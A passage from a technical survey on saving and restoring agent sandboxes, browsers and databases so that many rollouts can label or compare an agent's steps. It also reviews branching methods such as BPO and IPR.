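| Copying files and replaying actions | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
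| Firecracker with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2.57 s |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machines) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machines) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Copying files accounted for only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the earlier actions took 51%. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds don't lengthen a run, because they pass while the agent waits for the model. Over 12 complete searches, saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

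Labeling depends less on restore speed than tree search does, because a search restores a state to try another action or two, while a label rollout continues to the end of the task. In a run of 20 steps with eight rollouts after each of the first 19, the 152 restores would take 36 minutes with copying and replay, about a minute with E2B and 0.3 seconds with DeltaBox. But a full software-engineering attempt took He and colleagues 182 seconds on average. If the continuations are half as long, running them one after another takes almost four hours. Replacing replay with virtual machine snapshots would save about 35 minutes, and moving from those to DeltaBox would save about one minute more.

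Speed matters more when many short rollouts start at once. DeltaBox created up to 64 copies from one template at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. For training with 16 or 64 rollouts per update, Dong and colleagues estimated that the GPUs would be busy 95 to 97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66 to 67% with E2B and 47 to 57% with CubeSandbox. But their timings imply that the model generated all 64 rollouts in under four seconds, so DeltaBox's advantage would be much smaller for rollouts that last minutes.

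DeltaBox is also faster because it saves less than a full virtual machine snapshot. All copies of a task run inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's kernel and every file outside the task's code repository. DeltaBox doesn't roll these back, so if one rollout changes a settings file elsewhere on the disk, the next may start with that change. The 1.86-millisecond restore also works only if the worker has no other threads or child programs. If the agent has left a server running, DeltaBox has to restore from the CRIU backup, which took 9.29 milliseconds in tests on workers whose template was no longer in memory.

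Templates also use memory, and without a limit on their number, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates. It can also skip the memory snapshot after commands that only read, such as grep and cat, which made up 77% of checkpoints in one test. To return to a skipped checkpoint, it restores the last full one and reruns the commands that followed. A labeling program could save even more by using the previous step's snapshot for a step that only reads, with a longer agent context, because such a step leaves the environment essentially unchanged.

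### Saving only the disk

*SPROUT* runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and does not save the machine's memory. Every tool call is a shell command that must finish before the next one starts, and the agent may not run background processes. At the end of a turn, everything that can affect the next turn is therefore on the disk or in the agent context.

After each turn, *SPROUT* saves the changed disk blocks as a new layer. Storage use depends on how much the agent wrote, not on the size of the environment. The layers cover the whole disk, including packages and build results outside the project folder. To restore a state, *SPROUT* starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk, and each continuation writes its changes to its own layer.

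Under these rules, the agent in the price example couldn't keep a Python session open. It would have to load, raise and save the prices in a single command. Later steps would then depend only on the file, so a partial restore like the one that produced the labels 0 and 1 would be impossible.

The rule excludes tasks that need a server, a debugger or a database to keep running between turns. If developers later deploy the agent with background processes allowed, its chance of success from the same files may also be higher than the label. Some programs are slow to restart. The chip-design tool that Guo and colleagues used took 75 seconds to load a saved design, so a disk-only restore would be valid but slow.

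Wang and Zheng observe that current coding agents mostly save files rather than process memory, and infer that files are enough for most present uses. That may be right, but developers might save only files because saving memory has been impractical. Their design includes a Linux operation, not yet built, that would branch memory together with files.

It isn't always clear what a system saves. Yu and colleagues write that a fork in Shepherd, their software for controlling agents, captures files, processes and the agent's own state in one step. *SPROUT* describes Shepherd as saving only the agent's workspace. The narrower description fits the measurements better, at least for the forks that Yu and colleagues timed. Each fork took 134 to 143 milliseconds and added about 10 KB of storage, far less than the memory a small running program uses. Anyone who plans to use such a system for labels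 can test whether it saves running processes by starting a program that counts upward, saving the state, and checking whether a restored copy continues from the same number.

### What no sandbox snapshot covers

A snapshot can't undo what has happened on other computers. *Safe to Resume?* reports that none of the mechanisms it reviews can restore external state, even those that save files and memory together. Yu and colleagues classify an agent's actions by how far software can reverse them. Shepherd can roll back a file write directly. For a database write, the developer must supply a compensating action, such as deleting the row that the agent added. Shepherd can record an email or a call to a language model, but can't reverse either.

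Compensating actions are a weak basis for labels. Deleting an order may not give back its order number or restore the stock level. And if eight rollouts share one database, the agent in each can see orders from the others, even if every order is deleted afterward. Wang and Zheng suggest delaying actions that affect outside systems until the system accepts a branch. This would work for a notification email, but not for an order whose confirmation number the agent needs for its next step. Dong and colleagues propose repeating requests that change nothing, such as package downloads. This is usually safe, though a repeated download may bring a newer version.

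Recorded answers don't solve the problem either. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) notes that "deterministic replay" often means replay with the answers from outside already fixed. That is enough to rebuild the agent context up to the saved step, but a rollout soon takes actions that the original run never took, and those have no recorded answers.

Rollouts can also fail because time has passed since the state was saved. If a program saves a state on Monday and starts the rollouts on Thursday, the agent's login may have expired, and all eight rollouts may fail for a reason unrelated to the step. Setting the sandbox's clock back to Monday would help programs inside it, but a remote server would still reject the login.

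An open network connection has two ends, and the snapshot includes only one. The other computer may have closed the connection before the restore, and even if it hasn't, eight copies can't all continue it. DeltaBox's separate network program works for language models because the agent can resend a lost request. If a service keeps state from earlier requests, restoring a connection to it requires support from that service, unless the service runs inside the sandbox and is included in the snapshot.

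Copies can also be too similar. If a program in the sandbox generates random numbers, its memory contains the generator's state, so all eight copies will draw the same numbers. The label then depends on that one sequence, just as it can depend on the order of search results in a saved page. Giving the generator a new seed in each copy avoids this.

A simple check on a restore is to repeat the recorded next action in the copy and compare the files and the substance of the output with the original. The comparison should ignore details such as timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary folders. In a search for saved states that new runs could reuse, *SPROUT* found that only 2 of 248 runs matched an earlier history exactly, and it attributes the low number to such details. Comparing the files themselves produced 91 matches.

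## Saving and restoring browsers and databases

A browser agent changes the state of both the browser and the server that runs the website. A snapshot of the browser can restore the page exactly as the agent saw it, but if the server's data has changed since then, the page shows an outdated cart or inbox. To label a step of a web task, a program has to restore the browser and the server to the same point in time.

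### Where a web task keeps its state

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, a method that lets web agents search through alternative actions, divide a web task's state into temporary and persistent parts. For the shopping agent, the division looks like this:

| Part of the state | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Page and its scripts | an open color menu | temporary |
| Form text and scroll position | a postcode typed but not sent | temporary |
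| Open tabs | another shoe kept open for comparison | temporary |
| Cookies and local storage | the login cookie | persistent |
| Server session | the record that links the cookie to a customer | persistent |
| Database | cart, orders, stock | persistent |

Temporary state disappears when the page or tab closes, and an agent can usually rebuild it with a few clicks. But repeating the clicks may change persistent state a second time, because closing the page doesn't undo the first change.

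The parts also refer to one another. A login cookie often contains only an identifier, which the server looks up in its session records. If a program restores the cookie but the server has since deleted the session, the site treats the agent as logged out. Many forms contain a hidden token that the server checks on submission, so submitting a form from a restored page may cause an error if the server no longer accepts the token.

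Some simulated sites can be restored from less saved data. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes generated websites in which each page is a deterministic view of the database and the session, though it also counts the action history as part of the state. The server can redraw such a page from the database, the session and the page's address. More must be saved when a site does much of its work in scripts, because the open page then contains information that exists nowhere else.

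### Going back without a snapshot

The agents in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) often had to return to earlier pages, because they tried several actions and continued from the most promising result. Koh and colleagues decided against using the browser's back button because it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. It also doesn't undo changes on the server. After a click on "Add to cart", for example, the back button returns to the product page but leaves the item in the cart.

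Instead, they reset the environment and replayed the recorded actions. This works only if the reset undoes everything the actions changed and each action always has the same effect. Websites often break the second condition. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) warns that replay can drift because of slow loading, animations and other timing effects. If a product list appears half a second late, a recorded click can land on the wrong product, and every later action happens on the wrong page.

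WebOperator repeats fewer actions and checks the page as it goes:

1. During the search, it marks a page as a checkpoint if the page looks the same after a refresh and its address differs from that of the page before it.
2. To return to an earlier state, it opens a new tab and loads the address of the nearest checkpoint.
3. It repeats only the interactions that led from the checkpoint to the state, such as scrolling or filling in a field.
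4. At each of these actions, it compares the page with the version it stored on the first visit. It looks for the element that the agent used, compares the element's role, label and value, and then compares the elements around it.
5. If something doesn't match, it closes the new tab and stays where it was. If everything matches, it closes the old tabs and continues in the new one.

WebOperator compares only the surroundings of one element, so it can ignore a changed advertisement elsewhere on the page but can also miss a changed cart counter.

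These rules assume that the server hasn't changed, so WebOperator also has to detect actions that modify persistent state, which Dihan and colleagues call destructive. Before an action, it makes a quick guess:

- If the user isn't logged in, every action counts as safe.
- A click counts as safe unless it is on a button. Buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh" are also safe.
- Most other buttons count as potentially destructive, and so does pressing Enter after filling in a field.

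After the action, WebOperator checks the HTTP method of each request the browser sent. GET requests fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the action triggered any of these four, WebOperator marks all earlier states as invalid, makes the current page the new starting point and clears its list of untried actions.

The later check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first guess had flagged. It can also be wrong, because sites don't have to follow the conventional meanings of the HTTP methods. Some sites use POST for searches or usage statistics, so WebOperator can discard good states needlessly. A badly designed site may delete something in response to GET, and WebOperator would then keep states that no longer exist. The first rule is also wrong for the many shops that keep carts for visitors who haven't logged in. The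 later check can catch a click that adds the shoe to such a cart, but only after the shoe has been added.

On 155 WebArena tasks, adding a plain tree search to the agent lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions did not change the rate. A better rule for choosing actions then raised it to 58.7%, and the check in a second tab raised it to 60.0%, a gain of two tasks. These results give good reason to choose actions carefully but provide little evidence of how accurately WebOperator restores states.

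### Why labeling needs more than search does

A search has to find only one way to succeed, so when WebOperator makes an irreversible change, it can abandon the earlier states and continue from the new one. A labeling program needs many copies of the same state, and the rollouts themselves write to the database. If the first of eight rollouts buys the shoe, the other seven can no longer start from the state they should. A second tab doesn't help, because it uses the same account on the same server.

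How often this happens depends on the tasks. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 imitations of real websites with 3,518 tasks. A language model classified 35.6% of the tasks as changing persistent state. For many of the others, such as looking up a price, replay with checks may be enough.

Suppose an agent's task is to put exactly one pair of sneakers in the cart and report the total with shipping. The outcome check reads the cart from the database and compares the reported total with the correct one. At step 18, the agent clicks "Add to cart". To label this step, a program runs eight rollouts. In each one, it returns the browser to the product page, repeats the click and lets the agent continue. If the program also restores the server before each rollout, the agent always continues with one pair in the cart. It reports the right total in 6 of the 8 rollouts, so the label is 0.75.

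If the program restores only the browser, the cart still holds one pair from the original run, so the first rollout continues with two. If the agent doesn't remove the extra pair, the second rollout has three and the third has four.

| Rollout | Pairs after the click, browser and server restored | Pairs after the click, only browser restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
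| 8 | 1 | 9 |

If the agent never corrects the cart, the label is 0. If it removes the extra pairs in a third of the rollouts and is otherwise as reliable as before, the label averages 0.25. Either way, a correct click looks like a mistake. Rollouts from earlier steps have the same problem, because the agent goes on to click the button in those too.

Running the eight rollouts at the same time would be worse, since they would all add shoes to one cart. Saving the browser after the click avoids repeating the click, but that isn't enough for tasks that include paying. By the time labeling starts, the original run has bought the shoes and emptied the cart, but the restored page still shows one pair in the cart.

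*Returning to Development States* (2026) compared three ways of continuing a coding task that involved a warehouse database. Agents succeeded in 0 of 5 runs when they started from scratch, 0 of 5 when they received the saved code changes without the database, and 4 of 5 when they received a full snapshot. In the one failed snapshot run, the restore worked, but the agent declared the task complete without applying a remaining change to the database. Five runs per method is few, but the runs with only the code changes clearly failed because the outcome check needed data that those changes didn't contain. Used as labels, these results would have given the same progress a score of 0 or 0.8, depending only on how the program saved it.

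### Saving the browser and the server together

The reliable solution is to host the website oneself and save the browser and the server at the same moment, after the action's effects have finished. When the agent clicks "Add to cart", the browser sends a request, the server writes to the database, and the page updates its counter. A snapshot taken partway through could combine an updated database with a page still waiting for a reply that will never arrive in the restored copy.

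*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training web agents, counts the requests that a page has open and waits until there have been none for a short period, for example 500 milliseconds, before showing the agent the result. This is a sensible time to take a snapshot, but the server may still be working in the background, for example updating a search index.

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also handles background work. The system holds back new requests, waits for current requests and background jobs to finish, and then saves the database, the user's files and the browser profile as one version. If any part fails to save, the previous version remains the current one. The system preserves databases and user files exactly, but it may rebuild caches and search indexes, and it always recreates temporary connections.

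CUA-Sandbox also runs many copies of a site on one running application instead of starting a separate server for each. Every request carries an identifier that directs its reads and writes to one copy's data. This reduced memory use per copy by up to a factor of 9.2 and made rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast as with Docker. Keeping the copies separate is harder to guarantee than with separate servers, because the system must direct every resource correctly.

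Yan and colleagues tested whether agents do equally well in CUA-Sandbox and Docker. Four models each attempted WebArena, VisualWebArena (a version with image-based tasks) and OSWorld (desktop tasks). The success rate was higher in CUA-Sandbox in all twelve comparisons, usually by one to three percentage points, but by ten for one model on OSWorld. If the setups were equivalent, Docker should have scored higher in some comparisons by chance. CUA-Sandbox may have fewer technical failures, which would be an advantage. Still, labels from one setup may not match an agent's chance of success in the other.

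A browser profile usually contains cookies and local storage but not the memory of an open page. To save that memory too, Chai and colleagues combine CRIU with a file snapshot. The combination captures the browser's memory and the data its scripts hold. On restore, they close all network connections, and each copy opens new ones. They check that the server responds and that they can take a screenshot. In additional tests, they compare the page and the result of the outcome check before and after the restore. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove the two states are equivalent, especially when a page depends on outside services or events with unpredictable timing.

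### Ways to copy a database

A database is easier to copy than a browser, because its software already includes several ways to save and undo changes.

The fastest way to restore a database is often a transaction, a group of writes that take effect together when a program commits them. Within a transaction, the command SAVEPOINT marks a point, and ROLLBACK TO undoes all later writes without ending the transaction. A labeling program could set a savepoint after the agent's action, then run eight rollouts, checking the outcome and rolling back after each one. This copies no data, but all reads and writes have to go through one connection, so the rollouts can't run in parallel. The method works for simulated tools that the labeling program controls, but seldom for a website, because the website's own code commits after each request, and a commit removes the savepoint. Rolling back also leaves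 a few things changed. For example, in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the counter that assigns order numbers keeps its new value.

*Planarian* describes a way to undo committed writes. A program between the agent and the database adds one command before each write to copy the affected rows and another after it to record which rows the write touched. All three commands run in a single transaction, so the record can't be incomplete. To undo the writes, the program applies the records in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting new rows. It rejects any request it couldn't undo.

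This restores a database more reliably than a hand-written compensating action, but it still allows only one version at a time. *Planarian* therefore bars a forked sandbox from using the database unless the database can create its own branches, as Neon and Dolt can. After a rollback, *Planarian* also deliberately keeps the agent's memory of earlier attempts and adds a description of how they ended, which helps the agent recover from a mistake. A labeling program would have to remove this information, because an agent that knows how earlier rollouts failed has a different chance of success from the one being measured.

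Dumping and reloading works with almost any database. A program writes all the data to a file and later loads it into an empty database. The same file can be used to create any number of copies on different computers. Loading takes longer as the database grows, partly because the software has to rebuild the indexes.

PostgreSQL can also create a new database using an existing one as a template. This copies the stored data directly, so the indexes don't have to be rebuilt. No other session can be connected to the template during the copy, so the website has to disconnect briefly. The program can then make eight databases from the template, one for each rollout, and start a copy of the site on each.

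Copy-on-write clones are the best choice for large databases. Copying small blocks takes much less storage than copying whole files, because databases keep much of their data in a few very large files. Docker's usual file system copies a whole file when a program first changes any part of it. Lu and colleagues use a block-level system instead, which reduced the storage for each copy of WebArena's shop from 6.78 GiB to 28 MiB. Memory use rose slightly, from 1.63 to 1.74 GiB, so memory rather than storage may limit how many copies fit on one computer.

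In many simulated tool environments, the database is a set of objects in a Python program. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes tests in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools. Its software uses pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, to write one file containing the tool database, the agent's memory, the simulated customer's state, and whose turn it is. Leaving out the customer's state would cause the same kind of error as leaving out the server of a shop. For example, a customer who has already given an order number might be asked for it again and respond as if for the first time.

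### What current environments can restore

Many environments for web agents can return to their starting state but offer no ready way to resume in the middle of a task. WebArena is the best-known example. According to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), its official reset removes and restarts all containers, which takes minutes. WebArena's developers intended the reset to be used after a complete run of the benchmark. Between resets, all tasks share the same websites, so agents working at the same time see one another's changes. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports restarting the servers by hand after each pass through all the training tasks.

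The table compares how long several methods take. Lu and colleagues timed the launches of the WebArena shop, and Chai and colleagues timed the checkpoints and replays. The time for loading JSON, a text format for structured data, comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), who measured it in *MobileGym*, a simulated phone that runs in a browser.

| Environment | Method | Returns to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
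| WebArena, all sites | official reset | start of task | minutes |
| WebArena shop | new Docker container | start of task | 8.96 s |
| WebArena shop | new WEBSERV container | start of task | 1.78 s |
| MobileGym | loading saved JSON | any saved state | milliseconds |
| MobileGym | restoring a CRIU checkpoint | any saved state | 2.97 s |
| MobileGym | replaying 10 actions | state after the 10th action | 15.7 s |
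| CUA-Gym's web applications | restoring a CRIU checkpoint | any saved state | 3.21 s |
| CUA-Gym's web applications | replaying 10 actions | state after the 10th action | 11.3 s |

If each action adds the same amount of time to a replay, restoring a checkpoint is faster once there are two or three actions to repeat. For the first steps of a run, replay is about as fast and needs no stored checkpoints, as long as the site behaves the same way each time.

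WEBSERV can also clone a running container, and Lu and colleagues suggest using clones to return to earlier states. Their 1.78 seconds is the time to launch the shop, not to resume a half-finished task. The system may also be hard to operate. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* reproduced the WEBSERV setup and still found it fragile.

MobileGym is fast because its designers planned for restoring from the start. Large collections of posts and products are read-only, and everything the agent can change is in a small separate layer. A program can save this layer as JSON, load it into many copies and compare two states field by field. That comparison is a much stronger test of a restore than comparing screenshots. MobileGym is less realistic than a real phone, since its apps are imitations without real servers. Wu and colleagues found that 95.1%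 of the improvement from training in MobileGym carried over to real phones, but they measured this on 59 tasks chosen to show the effect of training, and they present it as evidence that transfer is possible, not as a full study.

The websites in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer-use tasks, work similarly. Each site keeps a separate JSON state for each browser cookie, and a management page lets task authors inspect, edit, save and reset it. A labeling program could presumably load the same state under eight cookies. It would also have to copy any files the agent had uploaded, because the site stores them separately. It couldn't restore anything on the open web, which agents may use in these tasks.

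*WebHarbor* resets its sites to a prepared starting state. It uses SQLite, which keeps a whole database in an ordinary file. Copying that file when no write is in progress would be a simple way to save the server's data in the middle of a task. The program would also need to save the cookies and the page.

On live websites, researchers can isolate only the browser. *AMBER* (2026), a training method for web agents, gives each rollout its own browser session so that cookies don't pass from one to another. *OpenWebRL* (2026) does the same for training on live sites and also records why each rollout ended, such as the agent running out of turns, the site blocking it or the browser crashing. This is useful for labels in any environment, because a crash isn't evidence about the agent's action and shouldn't count as a failure. Blocking is common. *WebHarbor* found that bot detection stopped about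 38% of the live tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 136 websites.

Dropping rollouts that crash can make a step look better than it is, because long rollouts have more chances to crash and may also fail the task more often. Keeping only the fastest rollouts can have the same effect. It is safer to restore the saved state and rerun the rollout, but long rollouts will still be underrepresented if they keep crashing. Rollouts on a live site can't be rerun this way because its state can't be restored.

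## Comparing alternative actions from one saved state

A program can restore a saved state to run many continuations of the same action or to try different actions. Training often has more need to try different actions, because whether an action should be made more likely depends on how it compares with the alternatives. An action labeled 0.75 is a poor choice if the other actions in that state would have earned 0.95, but a good one if they would have earned 0.3.

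Comparing actions from separate runs doesn't show which is better, because the runs reach different states. Suppose the shopping agent types a lucky query in one run, then clicks carelessly and still succeeds. In another run it types a poor query, chooses carefully among unsuitable shoes and fails. The careless click has the better result only because of the query. If both actions start from one snapshot, they share the same query, products and number of turns left, so any difference in their chances of success comes from the actions.

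Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, make the same point about models that predict how a visual control task responds to actions. Recorded behavior contains one action per state. Under a linear approximation, they prove that such data can't identify the effect of any change in action that the policy never makes within a state. When they ran two actions from one restored state and subtracted the outcomes, the part that depends on the state canceled out. On three tasks, models trained only on recorded behavior predicted an action's effect no better than a constant guess.

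### The sibling baseline

Actions tried from the same saved state are siblings. A simple way to score them is to let the agent choose K actions, continue each to the end once, and subtract from each result the average result of the others:

score of action k = G_k − (sum of the other K − 1 results) / (K − 1)

Here G_k is the return of action k, the final reward of its continuation. The subtracted average is the sibling baseline. The table shows four sibling actions for the shopping agent, all starting after it has opened the page for the correct shoe.

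| Action | Return | Average of the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clicks the right color | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| reads the product details | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| reads the reviews | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| clicks the wrong color | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Training on these scores makes the first three actions slightly more likely and the wrong click much less likely. The scores always add up to zero. As with GRPO, if the actions in a group all succeed or all fail, the group gives no training signal.

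On average, the score equals the advantage. The expected return of action a is Q(s,a). The agent chose the other actions independently in the same state, so their expected return is V(s). Including the action's own return in the average would multiply every score by (K − 1)/K, which here gives +1/4 and −3/4.

A single score is very noisy because it still depends on luck after the branch. In the earlier example, the agent recovered from the wrong click in 2 of 8 rollouts, so with only one continuation, that click would count as a success about a quarter of the time. At a success rate of 0.5, the score of one of four siblings has a standard deviation of 0.58, which is larger than most real advantages. Reinforcement learning can tolerate this noise because it averages over many states, but one score is too noisy to label a particular step.

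The argument also requires that the agent itself chooses the sibling actions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a method that clones the environment and tries every permitted type of action, such as going ahead, gathering more evidence or asking the user. It then continues from each one with the same frozen policy. The average result across these actions isn't V(s), because the policy wouldn't choose each type equally often. The method avoids this problem because it trains on which of two actions did better and so needs no baseline.

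### Preference pairs from an expert's run

Xiong and colleagues used paired comparisons to train agents in 2024. Their method, IPR (iterative step-level process refinement), has the agent depart from an expert's run:

1. Train a model to imitate successful runs by GPT-4. This gives the first agent.
2. Put the agent in the expert's position at step t and let it continue to the end.
3. Estimate labels for the expert's action and the agent's action at step t, with five rollouts each. The agent from operation 1 runs all of them.
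4. Keep the pair if the agent's label is lower by more than a threshold and its run also earned a lower final reward.
5. Train the agent on the pairs and repeat from operation 2.

IPR trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The preferred text is the entire rest of the expert's run, and the rejected text is the entire rest of the agent's. The labels determine which pairs are used, but the training doesn't single out the action at step t. Xiong and colleagues also train on pairs of complete runs and continue the imitation training.

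The comparison works in one direction only. If the agent finds a better action than the expert's, IPR discards the pair.

The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100 for agents based on Llama-2-7B. InterCodeSQL is the database task. ETO, the best method without step labels, trains on pairs of complete runs. Step-PPO uses the step labels as rewards in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

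| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

Some of these gaps are small. IPR leads ETO by about three of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. Xiong and colleagues also report the best training round for each method, and IPR's WebShop score rose from 63.6 after the first round to 71.3 after the fourth, then fell to 68.1 after the fifth. But they repeated the comparison with three other base models on WebShop and InterCodeSQL, and IPR scored 2.3 to 5.8 points higher in all six cases. Those results are hard to attribute to chance, though IPR also took about three times as long to train.

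Without the step pairs, the scores fell to 66.4 on WebShop, 58.0 on InterCodeSQL and 70.2 on unseen ALFWorld, close to ETO's. Without the pairs of complete runs, they fell only to 70.2, 59.3 and 72.4, so the step pairs helped more. Continued imitation mattered most, since the InterCodeSQL score dropped to 31.7 without it. Removing the step pairs also removed the labels used to select them, so this test doesn't show how much the five rollouts per action contributed. Measuring that would require a version with similar pairs chosen by final reward alone.

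The more recent *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no expert. A tool-using agent with 30 billion parameters first completes a task. The method then returns to some of the decision points in that run, restores the state before each alternative action, and continues each one at temperature zero. When one action leads to success and another to failure, the two become a pair, regardless of which came from the original run. DPO then trains only on the turn where the runs diverge.

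Training on the 1,150 pairs raised the agent's scores by 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points on three tool-use benchmarks, after imitation training had raised them by about 30 points or more. The 3.4-point gain is equivalent to three tasks out of 89. Each pair is based on only one continuation per action. At temperature zero there is little sampling noise, but the result reflects only the agent's most likely way of continuing, which may succeed or fail because of a detail much later in the run.

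### Branching Policy Optimization

He and colleagues use siblings directly in reinforcement learning, with no expert and no stored pairs. For each task, Branching Policy Optimization (BPO) builds a tree of runs:

1. The agent completes the task once. This is the main run.
2. For each step, BPO computes the entropy of the first token the agent could have written. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, so it measures how unsure the agent was.
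3. BPO picks the M steps with the highest entropy, at least 64 tokens apart, as branch points.
4. It restores the state before each of these steps K − 1 times. Each time, the agent chooses an action again and continues to the end.
5. It scores the K actions at each branch point, including the main run's, with the sibling baseline.
6. It passes each score back to the earlier steps on the same path, multiplied by 0.95 for every step of distance.
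7. It updates the agent on all these scores with PPO's objective, which limits how far one update can change the model.

With four branch points and four siblings at each, a tree contains 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 results.

BPO's published algorithm takes snapshots after choosing the branch points, but by then the main run is over and the sandbox has left those states. A working version has to save the state at every step as it happens, or replay the run to reach the branch points. The entropy of the first token measures uncertainty about the action only if that token carries information about the action. If every turn begins with the same word, this entropy is near zero even when the agent is very uncertain about what to do.

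### Why siblings reduce noise

The law of total variance splits the variance of a run's return G into two parts, for any step t:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | s_t)] + Var(V(s_t))

The first part comes from chance after the agent reaches state s_t. The second comes from the earlier steps, which lead some runs to good states and others to bad ones.

Now take K independent returns, each with variance v. Subtracting the average of the other K − 1 returns adds v/(K − 1), so each score has variance v × K/(K − 1). If the K runs all start from the beginning of the task, v includes both parts. If they start from s_t, v is only the first part. Siblings therefore reduce the variance of a score by

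K/(K − 1) × Var(V(s_t))

Suppose half of the shopping agent's runs find the right shoe and then succeed 90% of the time, and the other half don't find it and succeed 10% of the time. Events after the branch contribute 0.09 to the variance in outcomes, and events before it contribute 0.16. With K = 4, a score has variance 0.33 when the runs start from the beginning and 0.12 when they start from the shared state. Since the value of the state varies more between runs as the runs get longer, He and colleagues conclude that late branch points reduce the variance most.

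The result compares scores based on the same number of returns, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to produce them. Eight complete runs give a score to every step in all eight, while siblings score the actions at only one state. He et al. address this by spreading a fixed number of rollouts over several branch points. Their analysis predicts that variance is lowest with two siblings at each of as many branch points as possible. With 12 extra rollouts, their formula makes the variance proportional to K, the number of siblings per branch point, so it should double from K = 2 to K = 4 and double again at K = 8.

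The measurements showed the opposite. The variance of update size, relative to GRPO, fell from 0.71 at K = 2 to 0.47 at K = 4 and 0.43 at K = 8. The WebShop scores for the same values of K were 64.8%, 67.8% and 67.9%. He and colleagues explain that the minimum distance between branch points prevents BPO from using enough of them. That may be part of the reason, but the theory for a single branch point clearly doesn't explain how the whole method behaves.

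### Gains from branching

The table shows success rates in percent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues. RLOO is similar to GRPO but leaves each run's own return out of the average. The first three columns are for Qwen2.5-7B and the last for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebShop (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 60.4 | 58.3 | 22.8 | 58.1 |
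| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 | 61.0 |
| BPO | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 65.2 |

He and colleagues summarize the gain over GRPO and RLOO as 3.6 to 6.1 points at matched compute, but their results show gains of 4.8 to 5.9 points over GRPO and 7.0 to 8.1 over RLOO.

It is also unclear whether GRPO and BPO were compared using the same number of runs. GRPO used 8 runs per task, while the description of BPO mentions both trees of 7 results and trees of 13 cut down to match. The main WebShop result is the same as the one from the test with 13. A mismatch in the number of runs would make little difference, because 13 runs without branching scored 62.4%, only 0.3 points more than GRPO with 8. BPO still leads by 5.4 points at 13 results, and its rollouts are shorter because they start partway through the task.

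The choice of branch points accounts for about half of the gain on WebShop:

| Branch points | WebShop score |
|---|---|
| lowest entropy | 60.8% |
| random | 64.5% |
| evenly spaced | 65.2% |
| highest entropy | 67.8% |
| largest differences in value, according to a separate value network | 68.4% |

When the agent strongly favors one action, the alternatives sampled from that state are nearly identical, and rollouts from them are wasted. But uncertainty may be a weaker guide to where to branch in longer tasks. *SPROUT* found that entropy-based branching was no better than four independent attempts at solving tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks. Branching did better when the agent first read the test results of its failed attempts and then chose where to resume. *Returning to Development States* reports that snapshot branching did worse than independent retries on the Terminal-Bench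 coding tasks it tested, partly because the search continued from misleading intermediate states. Both papers measured success at solving tasks, not the effect of branching on training.

Snapshots added 0.6% to rollout time in WebShop, 2.4% in ALFWorld and 4.2% on SWE-bench. These figures include only the snapshots at branch points, not the restores. Saving the state at all 25 steps of a software task, at 1.9 seconds each, would take 48 seconds, which is about a quarter of the time for one attempt but only a few percent of the time for a whole tree. Even with its snapshots, BPO reached GRPO's final performance in less time: 8.2 hours instead of 13.5 on WebShop, 11.4 instead of 17.0 on ALFWorld, and 47.6 instead of 74.1 on SWE-bench.

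### Credit for steps before the branch

He and colleagues prove that the sibling score is unbiased at a branch point, and conclude that the whole update is unbiased. That conclusion fails for the other steps. Consider the score that action k at branch point t passes back to an earlier step. Before the agent chooses among the siblings, the expected return of each one is V(s_t), and so is the expected return of the others. Therefore

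E[score of action k | s_t] = V(s_t) − V(s_t) = 0

He et al. use this equation themselves in their proof about variance. But the earlier steps are already fixed when the agent reaches s_t, so the credit they receive averages zero however good or harmful they were, and multiplying it by 0.95 per step leaves that average at zero.

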